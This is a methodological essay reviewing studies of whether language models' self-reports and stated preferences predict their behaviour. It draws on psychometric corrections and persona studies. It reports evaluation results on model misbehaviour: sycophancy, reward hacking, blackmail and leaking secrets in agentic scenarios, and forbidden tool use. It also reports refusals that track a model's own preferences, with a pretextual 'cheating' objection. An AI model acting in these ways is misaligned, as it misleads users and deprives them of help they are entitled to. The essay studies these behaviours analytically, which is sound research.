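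Suppose a model has perfectly stable traits. Its questionnaire score in run i is its usual score plus sampling noise, and its task score is its usual behavior plus other sampling noise:

xᵢ = μₓ + eᵢ

yᵢ = μᵧ + fᵢ

A correlation uses only distances from the average, so μₓ and μᵧ drop out, leaving the correlation between e and f. If the two scores come from separate conversations, e and f are independent and their expected correlation is zero. This holds whether a model that describes itself as cautious acts cautiously or turns over all 32 cards. The pairing is also arbitrary, because a researcher could shuffle the task scores among runs with the same settings and the new pairs would be just as valid.

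Correlating two measures across repeated runs and reworded prompts of one model is like correlating 27 measurements of one adult's weight with 27 measurements of their height. The scale's errors are unrelated to the tape measure's, so the two sets of measurements would correlate only by chance. The lack of correlation wouldn't show that height and weight are unrelated across people, or that this person has no stable height.

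The 27 outputs differ by chance, but also in system prompt and temperature, which could shift the questionnaire and task results together. The three system prompts are nearly interchangeable, though, so there is little reason to expect large shifts. The regressions also include a separate intercept for each prompt and each temperature, which removes part of any shift the two measures share.

If independent noise were the only cause, though, about 5% of the 350 coefficients, or 17 or 18, should be significant, assuming the usual threshold. The researchers found 84, so noise alone doesn't explain the results. The prompts and temperatures may have had real effects in some models. The tests may also be too lenient, since Lin warns that conventional methods can mislead when there are few clusters (here, three prompts and three temperatures) and that answers which hardly vary can inflate significance.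 I can't tell which matters more. Either would fit the even split between human and non-human directions, because the human directions describe differences between people, and relations across people need not hold within one unit.

To test the role of separate conversations directly, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models questionnaires about the specific behavior in each task, including statements about intending to flip cards carefully. They then ran the task in either the same conversation or a new one.

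| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappears when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations. In the same conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input during the task, so a chance difference in those answers can affect what it does next. The questionnaire also seems to have changed the behavior it was meant to predict. Several models almost never gave in to the user after a questionnaire about independent judgment, but gave in 75 to 100% of the time in a fresh conversation.

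The correlation of .53 for honesty held up across separate conversations, which looks like a problem for my argument, but I suspect that much of it comes from the difference between the two policies in the questionnaire. Each correlation pools about 54 observations per model, from 27 combinations of settings and two versions of the questionnaire, each about a different policy. For honesty, one policy is to give well-calibrated confidence and the other is to keep confidence stable. The behavior score measures how well the model's behavior fits the policy in question. If a model more strongly endorses the policy it already follows, the correlation will be positive even if its runs differ only by chance. If this explains much of the .53, the 54 observations are closer to two data points for this purpose.

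In *The Personality Illusion*, Kocielnik and colleagues also gave models the Big Five questionnaire in the same conversation as the tasks, so the models could see their answers. The best trait's average correlation with behavior was still only about .06 or .07 for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. Separate conversations are therefore not the only reason the paper found such weak correlations. Broad traits would probably have predicted these tasks poorly under any arrangement.

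### Restricted range and unreliable scores

Psychologists have long had formulas for two things that weaken a correlation, and both are relevant here. One is range restriction. Suppose attitudes and behavior correlate at r in a full population, and a researcher studies a group whose attitudes spread only u times as widely. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter around it everywhere, the slope stays the same in the narrower group, and so does the scatter. Only the part of the variance in behavior that attitudes explain shrinks, from r² to u²r². The new correlation is:

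r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If Kraus's average of .38 is applied to a group with 40% of the original spread, the numerator is .4 × .38 = .152, the denominator is about .937, and r′ is about .16. The correlation falls by more than half even though nothing about how attitudes work has changed.

Instruction tuning narrows the spread in this way. *The Personality Illusion* compares six models before and after instruction tuning and finds that their self-reports vary less afterwards. The drop is given as 40% for the Big Five in the text, but as 60 to 66% across traits in a figure. If the missing variation were of the kind the formula assumes, a 40% drop would reduce a correlation of .38 to about .24, and a 60% drop would reduce it to .16. The researchers chose instruction-tuned models for the behavioral tasks because these models' self-reports were more stable. That stability helps in measuring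 each model's typical answer, but a correlation across runs needs the answers to vary. The paper notes that the scores for some combinations of model and trait varied too little to analyze.

The formula also works in reverse and would turn .16 back into .38, but this is valid only if the remaining variation is the same kind as the missing variation. For example, when a company hires only applicants with high test scores, the remaining differences between them are still differences in ability. The differences between runs of one prompt are noise rather than differences in attitude, so the correction for range does not apply to them.

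Unreliability is the other thing that weakens a correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that isn't error. If errors in the two scores are independent, then:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the attitude measure had a reliability of .8 and the behavior measure .5, a true correlation of .6 across people would appear as .6 × √(.8 × .5), or about .38. Psychologists use the correction for attenuation to recover the .6, dividing the observed correlation by √(.8 × .5).

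The correction doesn't work for repeated runs of a single prompt. All the variance between such runs is error, so both reliabilities and the expected correlation are zero, and the correction divides zero by zero. The same questionnaire may still measure differences between models very reliably. Reliability depends on which units the researcher wants to tell apart, so a figure for one kind of unit can't be applied to another.

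Kocielnik and colleagues report a case where this is easy to see. Cronbach's alpha is a common estimate of reliability that rises when the items of a scale go up and down together. For extraversion, its average across the 11 models was .24 when only the settings varied and .86 when the models played different characters. The items were the same and so were the models, but in the second case there was something for the items to agree about. (GPT-4o Mini, which gave almost constant answers, accounts for part of the low figure.)

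They also report how well each score in one session correlated with the same score in the other, which allows a rough correction for unreliability. For honesty, these correlations were .81 for the questionnaire and .45 for the behavior. Dividing the separate-session correlation of .53 by √(.81 × .45) gives about .88. For risk-taking, they were .23 and .41, which raises the correlation from .12 to about .39. I wouldn't put much weight on either result. In one of the two sessions, the behavior came after a questionnaire that may have changed it, so the sessions are not true repeats. Dividing a small correlation by a small, uncertain number also gives a very uncertain result. The correction can't be calculated for sycophancy, because behavior in the two sessions correlated at −.02 and a reliability can't be negative.

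### Changing the trait on purpose

*The Personality Illusion* includes a stronger test, which changes what the model says about itself and checks whether its behavior changes too. This avoids the problem of independent noise, because the same instruction comes before both the questionnaire and the task. It also widens the range of stated traits, which is narrow in ordinary runs.

The researchers did this for two pairs of traits and tasks. In one experiment, they told the models to be agreeable, using prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and measured sycophancy. In the other, they described a disciplined, goal-oriented character and measured risk-taking. They used three styles of prompt from earlier research, with three sets of adjectives for each, and compared the results with those from the default system prompts.

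The analysis uses the scores to predict whether a persona prompt was present, rather than the reverse. It uses logistic regression, so a coefficient β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that a persona prompt was present by e^β.

| Persona | Score used to detect it | β across the three prompt styles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
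| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The paper's main coefficients for the agreeable persona are 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplies them by 1.03. None of the risk-taking coefficients was significant. The sycophancy coefficients ranged from non-significant to significant at the .001 level, depending on the prompt style, so the agreeable persona had a detectable effect on behavior in at least one prompt style.

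This is much better evidence of a gap between words and deeds than the correlations across runs, but it has several weaknesses. The questionnaire covers much the same qualities as the persona prompt, so a model can score high by repeating its instructions. A person told to fill in a form as an agreeable character would do the same, and might then judge a moral dilemma exactly as before. The personas also changed traits other than their target. The self-regulated one raised self-reported conscientiousness more than self-regulation (β of 4.2 to 4.8) and lowered openness and agreeableness, so any effect on risk-taking could be the net result of several traits with opposing effects. The researchers picked these two tasks because they had shown the most counterintuitive patterns in the earlier analysis, so the tasks are a poor guide to how personas affect behavior in general.

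The coefficients for self-reports and behavior aren't directly comparable, either, because the self-report model includes six traits and the behavior model has a single predictor. A coefficient of 3.95 mainly means that the self-reports with and without the persona hardly overlap. The effect would be easier to judge from how often the models gave in to the user with and without the persona.

Research on people also gives little reason to expect a large change in behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues note that human traits rarely correlate with specific behaviors above about 0.20. Even if such a correlation were entirely causal, raising a trait by two standard deviations would change the behavior by only 0.4 standard deviations. With two groups of equal size, that would give a β of roughly 0.4. The largest sycophancy coefficient, 0.32, is not far below that. The lay summary of the 2026 conference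 version of *The Personality Illusion* describes the effect of personas on behavior as "much weaker" than their effect on self-reports, which fits these numbers better than saying behavior didn't change.

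## Correlating a model's words and deeds across situations and options

Researchers can also get many data points from one model by measuring it in many situations. For example, a model can forecast, for each subject on a test, how often it will give in to a user who disputes a correct answer. Researchers can also compare options instead of situations. If a model ranks 50 charities, they can check whether it treats the ones near the top differently when a user mentions them.

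In the human counterpart to this design, Davidson and Morrison tested whether one person's attitudes toward different methods of contraception predicted that person's behavior. Comparing a model across situations avoids the main problem with repeated runs, because differences between situations recur. A model that gives in on 60% of law questions and 10% of physics questions will show about the same difference if researchers repeat the test, so they can check its forecasts against a stable difference.

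### Nine tests of self-prediction

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar applied this design to nine evaluations and 12 model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six come from testing Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, once with step-by-step reasoning switched off and once with a little of it.

For each condition, they described the situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such situations it would show the behavior. The "self-report" column below gives the correlation between these answers and the measured rates, averaged over models. The last column gives the same correlation for a forecast that uses only the other models' average rate in the same condition.

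| Evaluation | What the model might do | Conditions | Self-report | Other models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answer a test question correctly | 23 | .06 | .83 |
| Sycophancy | Abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees | 23 | .03 | .67 |
| Reward hacking | Pick a wrong answer that earns more points | 23 | .02 | .89 |
| DiscrimEval | Treat applicants for loans, jobs or parole differently by age, sex or race | 33 | −.11 | .31 |
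| MASK | Assert something it doesn't believe, under pressure | 9 | .08 | .73 |
| PropensityBench | Use a forbidden tool, under pressure | 10 | .00 | .46 |
| τ² policy | Change a flight booking against the airline's rules | 7 | .01 | −.09 |
| τ² transfer | Pass a customer on to a human agent | 7 | .08 | .38 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die | 24 | .19 | .30 |

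Anyone who tries many wordings of a question and reports the best one will find some correlation by luck. To prevent this, Blandfort and Pawar divided the conditions in advance. Of the 57 subjects in the capability test, for example, they used 34 to choose the wording and set aside 23 as a frozen test split, which they scored only once. They tuned nothing on agentic misalignment, which was new to the procedure. They also wrote down 13 predictions before scoring. Nine held, one held partly, and three failed.

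Without the frozen split, one of the failures would have looked like self-knowledge. In the conditions used for tuning, models' forecasts fit their own behavior clearly better than they fit other models' behavior, with advantages of .21 on PropensityBench and .17 on the capability test. In the frozen conditions, the advantages were −.11 and .03.

### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain error. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation it could reach.

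Suppose a model's true rate of giving in is 50% in one subject, and researchers measure it with 20 questions. The standard deviation of the measured rate is √(.5 × .5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. If the true rates in different subjects also have a standard deviation of 11 points, half the variance in the measured rates is error and their reliability is .5. Even predictions that matched every true rate would correlate with the measured rates at only √.5, or about .71.

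Blandfort and Pawar estimated each ceiling by simulation. They took the measured rates and the number of samples behind each one, generated 300 pairs of artificial repeats of the whole test, and correlated the two repeats in each pair. The square root of the average correlation is the ceiling. Dividing an observed correlation by it is half of the correction for attenuation, since it allows for error in the behavior but not in the statements. (The statements were fairly stable anyway, with reliabilities of .8 to .95.)

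They dropped six combinations of model and evaluation because the reliability was below .5, and nine more because the model never showed the behavior, which left 93 of 108. The rule is sensible for correlations, but it discards some accurate self-reports. On PropensityBench, every model said that it would never use the forbidden tool. GPT-5.5 never used it in any of the ten test conditions, so its words and deeds matched. Its results are left out of the average because, as in Greta's group, a correlation can't be calculated when the behavior doesn't vary.

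### What the model adds to the forecast

The average of .04 for direct self-report could mean that models have little knowledge of their own behavior, or that a short description of a situation gives them too little information. Blandfort and Pawar therefore gave the models more information and also changed whom the question was about.

| Information | Whose behavior the question is about | Average r |
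|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | .19 |
| The same rates, shown to a different model | The model that produced them | .28 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | .24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | .28 |
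| The exact test questions | Each other model itself; the forecast is the average of their answers | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Nobody is asked | .53 |

Showing the models the exact questions raised the correlation from .04 to .24. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well; the difference of about .03 is well within chance.

The average of what other models said about themselves predicted the target model's behavior even better, at .35. This comparison is a little unfair, since averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors and usually beats a single forecast. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at .27 with that model's own behavior and at .25 with the behavior of other models.

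In a smaller test, six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, forecast how accurate Llama-3.3-70B would be in each subject. The other five models' forecasts had correlations of .29 to .50 with its actual accuracy. Llama's forecast, for a model with its own name, had a correlation of .07.

Naming the model as the subject did change the level of the estimates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. The lower estimates can be more accurate. On reward hacking, models' estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high on average, while their estimates for themselves were only 2 points too low.

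### Normative and distinctive agreement

The forecast from other models' behavior does so well because models often react alike to the same situations. Write the rate of model m in situation i as a sum:

yₘᵢ = μ + aₘ + sᵢ + dₘᵢ

Here μ is the overall average, and aₘ is how much more of the behavior model m shows than other models in general. Similarly, sᵢ is how much more of it models in general show in situation i, and dₘᵢ is the remainder, which is specific to this model in this situation. A correlation across situations within one model removes μ and aₘ, because they are constant, but keeps sᵢ and dₘᵢ. A model can therefore score well by getting only sᵢ right.

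Psychologists have the same problem when they compare people's profiles. Nearly everyone describes themselves as more friendly than cruel, so two strangers' self-descriptions usually correlate. Normative agreement is the part of a match that comes from the average person's profile. Distinctive agreement is what remains after subtracting that average, and it shows whether a description fits that particular person.

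The invented example below shows how far apart the two can be. It gives one model's forecast and actual rates of giving in to users, in percent. I assume, for simplicity, that the other models' average forecasts equal their average actual rates.

| Subject | Other models' average | This model says | This model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| History | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Biology | 30 | 30 | 30 |
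| Physics | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The model's words and deeds correlate at .60, which would be impressive in most attitude research. Subtracting the other models' average from both columns leaves −5, 10, 0, −10 and 5 for the words, and 5, −10, 0, 10 and −5 for the deeds. These correlate at −1. The model's words correctly reflect that philosophy is harder to defend than arithmetic, which is true for every model, but they get the direction wrong wherever this model differs from the others' average.

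To estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular, Blandfort and Pawar calculate a model-specific share:

share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

In this formula, r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing r_pool by c corrects for measurement error, and squaring the result gives the share of the reliable variance that other models' behavior explains. The rest is specific to the model. In the median combination of model and evaluation, r_pool / c is .69, so the model-specific share is 1 − .69², or about .52, and roughly half of the reliable variance is common to all the models.

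The share varies widely between evaluations. It is about .04 for capability and .10 for reward hacking, where a model could hardly show any self-knowledge even if it had some. It is .62 for PropensityBench, .76 for DiscrimEval and about .97 for τ² policy. The τ² policy figure is rough because the test has only seven conditions, and with so few, chance typically moves a correlation by about .4. The share also depends on which other models are in the pool, and Blandfort and Pawar use it only to rank the evaluations. Still, a self-report correlation of −.11 on DiscrimEval is stronger evidence about self-knowledge than one of .06 on the capability test.

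They also calculated partial correlations, which show how well a forecast tracks a model's behavior after controlling for other models' behavior. This comes close to measuring distinctive agreement. The average was .04 for direct self-report, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and .12 for forecasts from the exact test questions, with an interval from .05 to .20. The second correlation is small but probably not zero. Some of it may come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge, since a good reader could also pick up something that the average of the other models misses.

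One result in the paper's appendix, on the tendency to say yes, fits less well with the conclusion that models have only a general picture of AI assistants. The paper measures this tendency by how much more often a model endorses a behavior when that requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". This gap hardly correlates across models, so general knowledge about AI shouldn't help much in predicting it. Yet across 40 categories of questions, three of four untrained models predicted their own gaps with correlations of .46, .76 and .76, while the fourth got −.17. If other models' forecasts fit those gaps less well, this would be distinctive agreement.

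Blandfort and Pawar then trained each of the four models on records of its own answers. After training, Llama's forecasts correlated at .93 with its new behavior but at only .74 with the recorded behavior, because the training had also changed how it answered.

Normative agreement still has value. A person who prefers health to illness, as everybody does, and acts accordingly is being consistent. Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can use the raw correlation, whatever its source. The distinctive part matters when someone claims that a model's statements reveal something about that model.

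### Preferences that predict advice

Correlations are much stronger in research on what models prefer than in research on what they expect to do. Working at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models from two unnamed companies for *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They chose 72 entities that a user might donate money to and asked each model which it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs. They used the answers to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings correlated at .91 or .92 in every model.

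In separate conversations, Slama and colleagues then looked at what the models did when a user mentioned these entities. Each data point is an entity, so each correlation describes one model.

| Behavior | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | .94 to .98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | .80 to .91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice | .57 to .83 |
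| Answering reading questions correctly when the prize money goes to the entity | From −.24 to .64, depending on the model |

The correlations between words and deeds in the donation results are among the highest in any study of models. However, the "deed" here is another statement, given in answer to a question close to the original one. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, to reduce refusals, which may have led the model to use its own preferences.

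The refusals are more interesting because the models weren't asked for a preference. The researchers counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer, up to 100, and all five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked low. The models' stated reasons for refusing could also be misleading. One task was to answer reading questions for prize money. If the money went to an entity it ranked lower, one model was more likely to object that helping would be cheating.

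On the reading questions, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of .55 and .64. A third tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, and the other two showed no clear relation. The model with the .64 correlation answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. Averaging over thousands of questions can make even a tiny effect consistent enough to produce a high rank correlation.

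The researchers also gave the models harder tasks that require several steps and tools, such as web research and computer security puzzles. They found no significant effect of preference in any model. But they used only the five most and five least preferred entities, with five attempts at each task, and they warn that this was too little data to detect a small effect.

Blandfort and Pawar point out that studies of this kind lack a baseline that leaves out the model under test. If all five models favored the same entities, one model's ranking would predict another's donation advice about as well as its own, and the figures of .94 to .98 would be mostly normative. Swapping the rankings between models would show whether this is the case. But the mixed results for accuracy can't be entirely normative, because a reaction shared by all the models would move all their results in the same direction.

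A shared ranking could still influence what a model does. The harder problem is that the study is correlational, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge. A model may have learned from its training text that some organizations are well regarded, and that could produce both its stated preference and its advice without one causing the other.

### Preferences that don't work as incentives

An experiment can test for causation by changing only which outcome is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and public policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as people of a certain religion. They fitted each model's choices with a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome a utility u.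 In its simplest form:

P(i chosen over j) = Φ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose utility is higher by 1 has about an 84% chance. On average across models and domains, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% in every case. By this measure, the models' preferences were very coherent.

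The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which didn't see the outcomes, judged which text was better in each of the 8,400 pairs.

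| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, compared with a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make an effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect, compared with 25 for the plea to make an effort. Even the upper limit of the interval corresponds to a correlation of only about .11, by the conversion that turns a correlation of .38 into 62%. The true value would be lower still, because the pairs came from opposite ends of the ranking.

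The other comparisons rule out several easy explanations. The models could write better than they normally did, and the judges could detect the improvement. The effort prompt, for example, made the incident reports about 66 words longer, while no measured feature of the texts reliably distinguished those written for preferred outcomes. The models also responded to the causes, writing worse for harmful ones even after the researchers removed outright refusals. But the researchers had chosen harmful causes that developers had probably trained all models to avoid. The quality of the work therefore varied with a reaction the models shared, not with each model's own ranking.

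Part of the explanation may be that the less preferred outcomes were still good ones. A model might prefer saving lives in one country to saving them in another, and consider either worth a decent essay. But this doesn't explain why Zhou and Ackerman found that offering a preferred outcome was no better than offering none. A more serious doubt is whether the models took the prize seriously. In the comments on the LessWrong post *do llms have desires*, one reader remarks that it is hard to put human lives at stake in an essay-writing task and keep the task realistic. The reply is that a more explicit prompt would also hint at what the researchers want.

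The two preference studies agree better than their headline results suggest. Preferences predict what a model recommends and which requests it refuses, but they have little or no effect on how well it does a task. Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may push them to do every task well, whoever benefits, and so hide the effect of preferences. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce a consistent ranking but don't motivate anything. The effort prompt worked, which shows that helpfulness training doesn't always push models to do their best. This weakens the first explanation but doesn't rule it out.

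Preferences can also shift between a questionnaire and a situation with another player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the weights models put on different goals in one-off choices with the weights implied by their moves in strategic games. Every model put a high weight on the environment in one-off choices and a much lower weight on it in the games. The weight on the partner's payoff was also lower in the games. These are changes in level, which could occur even if the rank order of the goals stayed the same.

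### How the answer format changes the correlation

The correlation also depends on which answers the researchers allow. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models that denied they would ever misbehave could still say which of two situations they were more likely to misbehave in. Asking for such comparisons raised the average correlation from .04 to .22 without giving the models any more information.

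*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in 24 models by comparing their stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines these as the principles a model says it follows and the principles that govern its decisions in specific situations. To get the stated ranking, Mahajan and colleagues asked each model to choose between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. To get the revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflict and recorded which value it favored. They then correlated the two rankings across the 16 values within each model.

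When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlations between the two sets of answers varied widely. When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, but still had to pick a side in the dilemmas, the correlations generally rose, from about .2 to about .7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. When models could decline to choose in both parts, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

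Llama's increase from .2 to .7 doesn't mean that it became more consistent. The dilemmas and the forced choices in them were the same, and only the way of collecting its statements had changed. The ranking leaves out neutral answers, so allowing them removes the comparisons in which the model had no firm view and would otherwise have picked a side more or less arbitrarily. What remains is a ranking of its stronger preferences, and these predict its choices better. (With only 16 values, the correlation for any one model is still imprecise.)

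The drop to zero needs equally careful interpretation, because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so their revealed rankings rested on only a few choices. Suppose a model answers "it depends on the case" when asked whether honesty matters more than privacy, and "it depends" again when given a specific case. Most people would call that consistent, but the method discards both answers and computes the correlation from the rest. A study that allows neutral answers should therefore report how many there were and whether they matched, alongside the correlation.

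Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated values by putting each model's own stated ranking into the system prompt before the dilemmas. This made a few small models slightly more consistent and many others less consistent, including all the Claude models. As with the personas in *The Personality Illusion*, describing a model's values in the prompt was not enough to make it act on them.

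The answer format affects which models look most consistent. Among the 16 models scored on a general capability index, more capable models tended to have higher correlations when neutral answers were allowed only for the abstract questions (ρ = .58). The relation was slightly negative (−.2) with forced choices in both parts and about zero with neutral answers allowed in both.

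## Treating personas as a population of people

Researchers can make a study of one model look much more like a study of people by telling the model to play many characters, or personas. Each persona answers a questionnaire and does a task, so a hundred personas give a hundred pairs of numbers, which researchers can correlate as they would for a hundred people. Whether the correlation means the same thing as it does for people depends partly on what the model is supposed to represent.

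### One respondent or many

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers to the same prompt vary somewhat, or a population in which each answer comes from a different individual. Earlier researchers had made both assumptions, so Sühr and colleagues tried each in turn.

One study treated each model as an individual and compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a personality test online. The test contains some statements about being introverted and others about being extraverted, and people who agree with one kind usually disagree with the other. The models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, this bias toward agreeing was close to zero in the average person, 0.6 in GPT-4 and as high as 1.5 in the other two models. GPT-4's bias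 was larger than that of 89% of people. Such a comparison needs only one score per model, because the variation comes from the people.

To check whether a questionnaire measures the traits it is meant to, researchers need respondents who differ. They look, for example, at whether respondents who score high on one extraversion item also tend to score high on the others. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) point out that "no instrument can be validated on a single individual". They assumed that a model is a population, and collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models at randomly chosen temperatures. They had to drop GPT-4 Turbo because it gave the same answer to some items every time. In the other two models, the answers didn't group into the questionnaire's six intended traits, and the researchers suggest that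 such traits may not exist in language models.

The 401 responses can't support a conclusion that strong. They are repeated runs of one prompt, and the noise between such runs wouldn't group into six traits even if the model had all six.

The population view has some basis, because a model learns from text by countless authors and can reproduce many of their opinions on request. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) reviews attempts to use this ability for opinion research and compares them to the "People Machine" of John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, which sorted American voters into 480 types. But when Sühr and colleagues left out the personas, the answers varied too little to analyze, even at higher temperatures.

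Whether to treat a model as many people or as one respondent depends on the claim. Researchers studying how rural voters might answer a survey can use a model as a distribution of many people, provided that its answers match the voters' answers. But a test of whether GPT-4's behavior matches its answers about what it would do has only one respondent, even though GPT-4 can play many characters.

### How a persona study works

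Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, developed a detailed version of the method and tested it on 18 models. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.)

The researchers began with 50 short self-descriptions, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes". They combined these with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 versions of each questionnaire. They used the same combinations for every questionnaire so that they could match scores across questionnaires. They put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

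The first test was whether two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, agreed. The table gives the average correlation between the two questionnaires for the same trait and for different traits. The last column ignores the sign of the correlations and is the difference between two of the study's published averages.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 |
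| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .56 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 |
| Llama 2 70B, before instruction tuning | .00 | .02 |

In the larger instruction-tuned models, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlate strongly. But different traits also correlate much more than they do in people, where the Big Five are only weakly related, possibly because the models sort characters into generally admirable and generally unpleasant ones. The shared answer formats may also contribute, because a format that draws higher ratings can raise scores on both questionnaires.

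Serapio-García and colleagues wanted a difference of at least .40 between the two columns, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat fell short of it. Sühr and colleagues gave 100 personas to each of three models and found that none of the models reproduced the five separate traits. The two studies agree more about these model families than their overall conclusions suggest. The 1,250 versions contain only 50 biographies, so treating them as 1,250 independent people would be pseudoreplication.

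To test behavior, the researchers wrote stronger personas. They used 104 adjectives such as "talkative" and "silent", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", to set each of the five traits at nine levels. This gave 45 profiles, which they combined with the 50 self-descriptions to make 2,250 personas. Four models then wrote texts such as social media posts, 25 for each persona. The researchers rated all four models as excellent at expressing the requested personality.

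This method has advantages over repeated runs. Differences between personas recur, as differences between situations do, and the personas restore some of the variation that instruction tuning removes. Researchers can also change a persona's age or religion and leave everything else about it the same, which is impossible with people.

### Consistent characters, inconsistent model

Suppose a model plays five characters, and researchers ask each one how many of ten requests for personal details it would refuse. Then they make the ten requests. They also test the model without any character.

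| Character | Says | Does |
|---|---|---|
| Retired spy | 9 | 9 |
| Lawyer | 7 | 7 |
| Teacher | 5 | 5 |
| Student | 3 | 3 |
| Influencer | 1 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 2 |

Across the five characters, the correlation between stated and actual refusals is 1, and the gap between them is zero for every character. Without a character, the model says it would refuse nine requests but refuses two. The persona data accurately describe characters such as the spy and the influencer, but they don't show how consistent the model is without a character.

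The characters could be this consistent for two reasons. First, the persona text may state the attitude. If it says that the spy trusts nobody with her address, that sentence is in the model's context during both the questionnaire and the requests. Second, the text may say only that she is a retired spy, and the model may infer the rest from a general picture of spies as secretive people who worry about their privacy and protect it. Psychologists call a person's beliefs about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. Novelists write consistent characters in the same way, without sharing their attitudes.

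A shared cause is no reason by itself to dismiss the correlation, because human studies also rely on one. An underlying attitude leads a person both to tick a box about exercise on a questionnaire and to exercise, and for a persona the text plays the part of that attitude. But a persona prompt makes it much easier for the attitude to affect behavior, because people don't carry a written description of themselves into every situation. Their attitude has to come to mind and compete with habit, tiredness and other people, and many good intentions fail at this point.

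The size of the correlation also depends on how extreme researchers make the personas. Most people are near the middle on most traits, whereas the nine-level design has as many personas at the extremes as in the middle. If a set of personas has twice the spread of a human population, the formula for range restriction, with u = 2, turns a correlation of .38 into about .63. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) cites two studies that predicted people's questionnaire scores from their own words, with correlations of .37 and about .42. Characters whose prompts call them extremely talkative should easily produce higher correlations, even if they are no more sincere than people.

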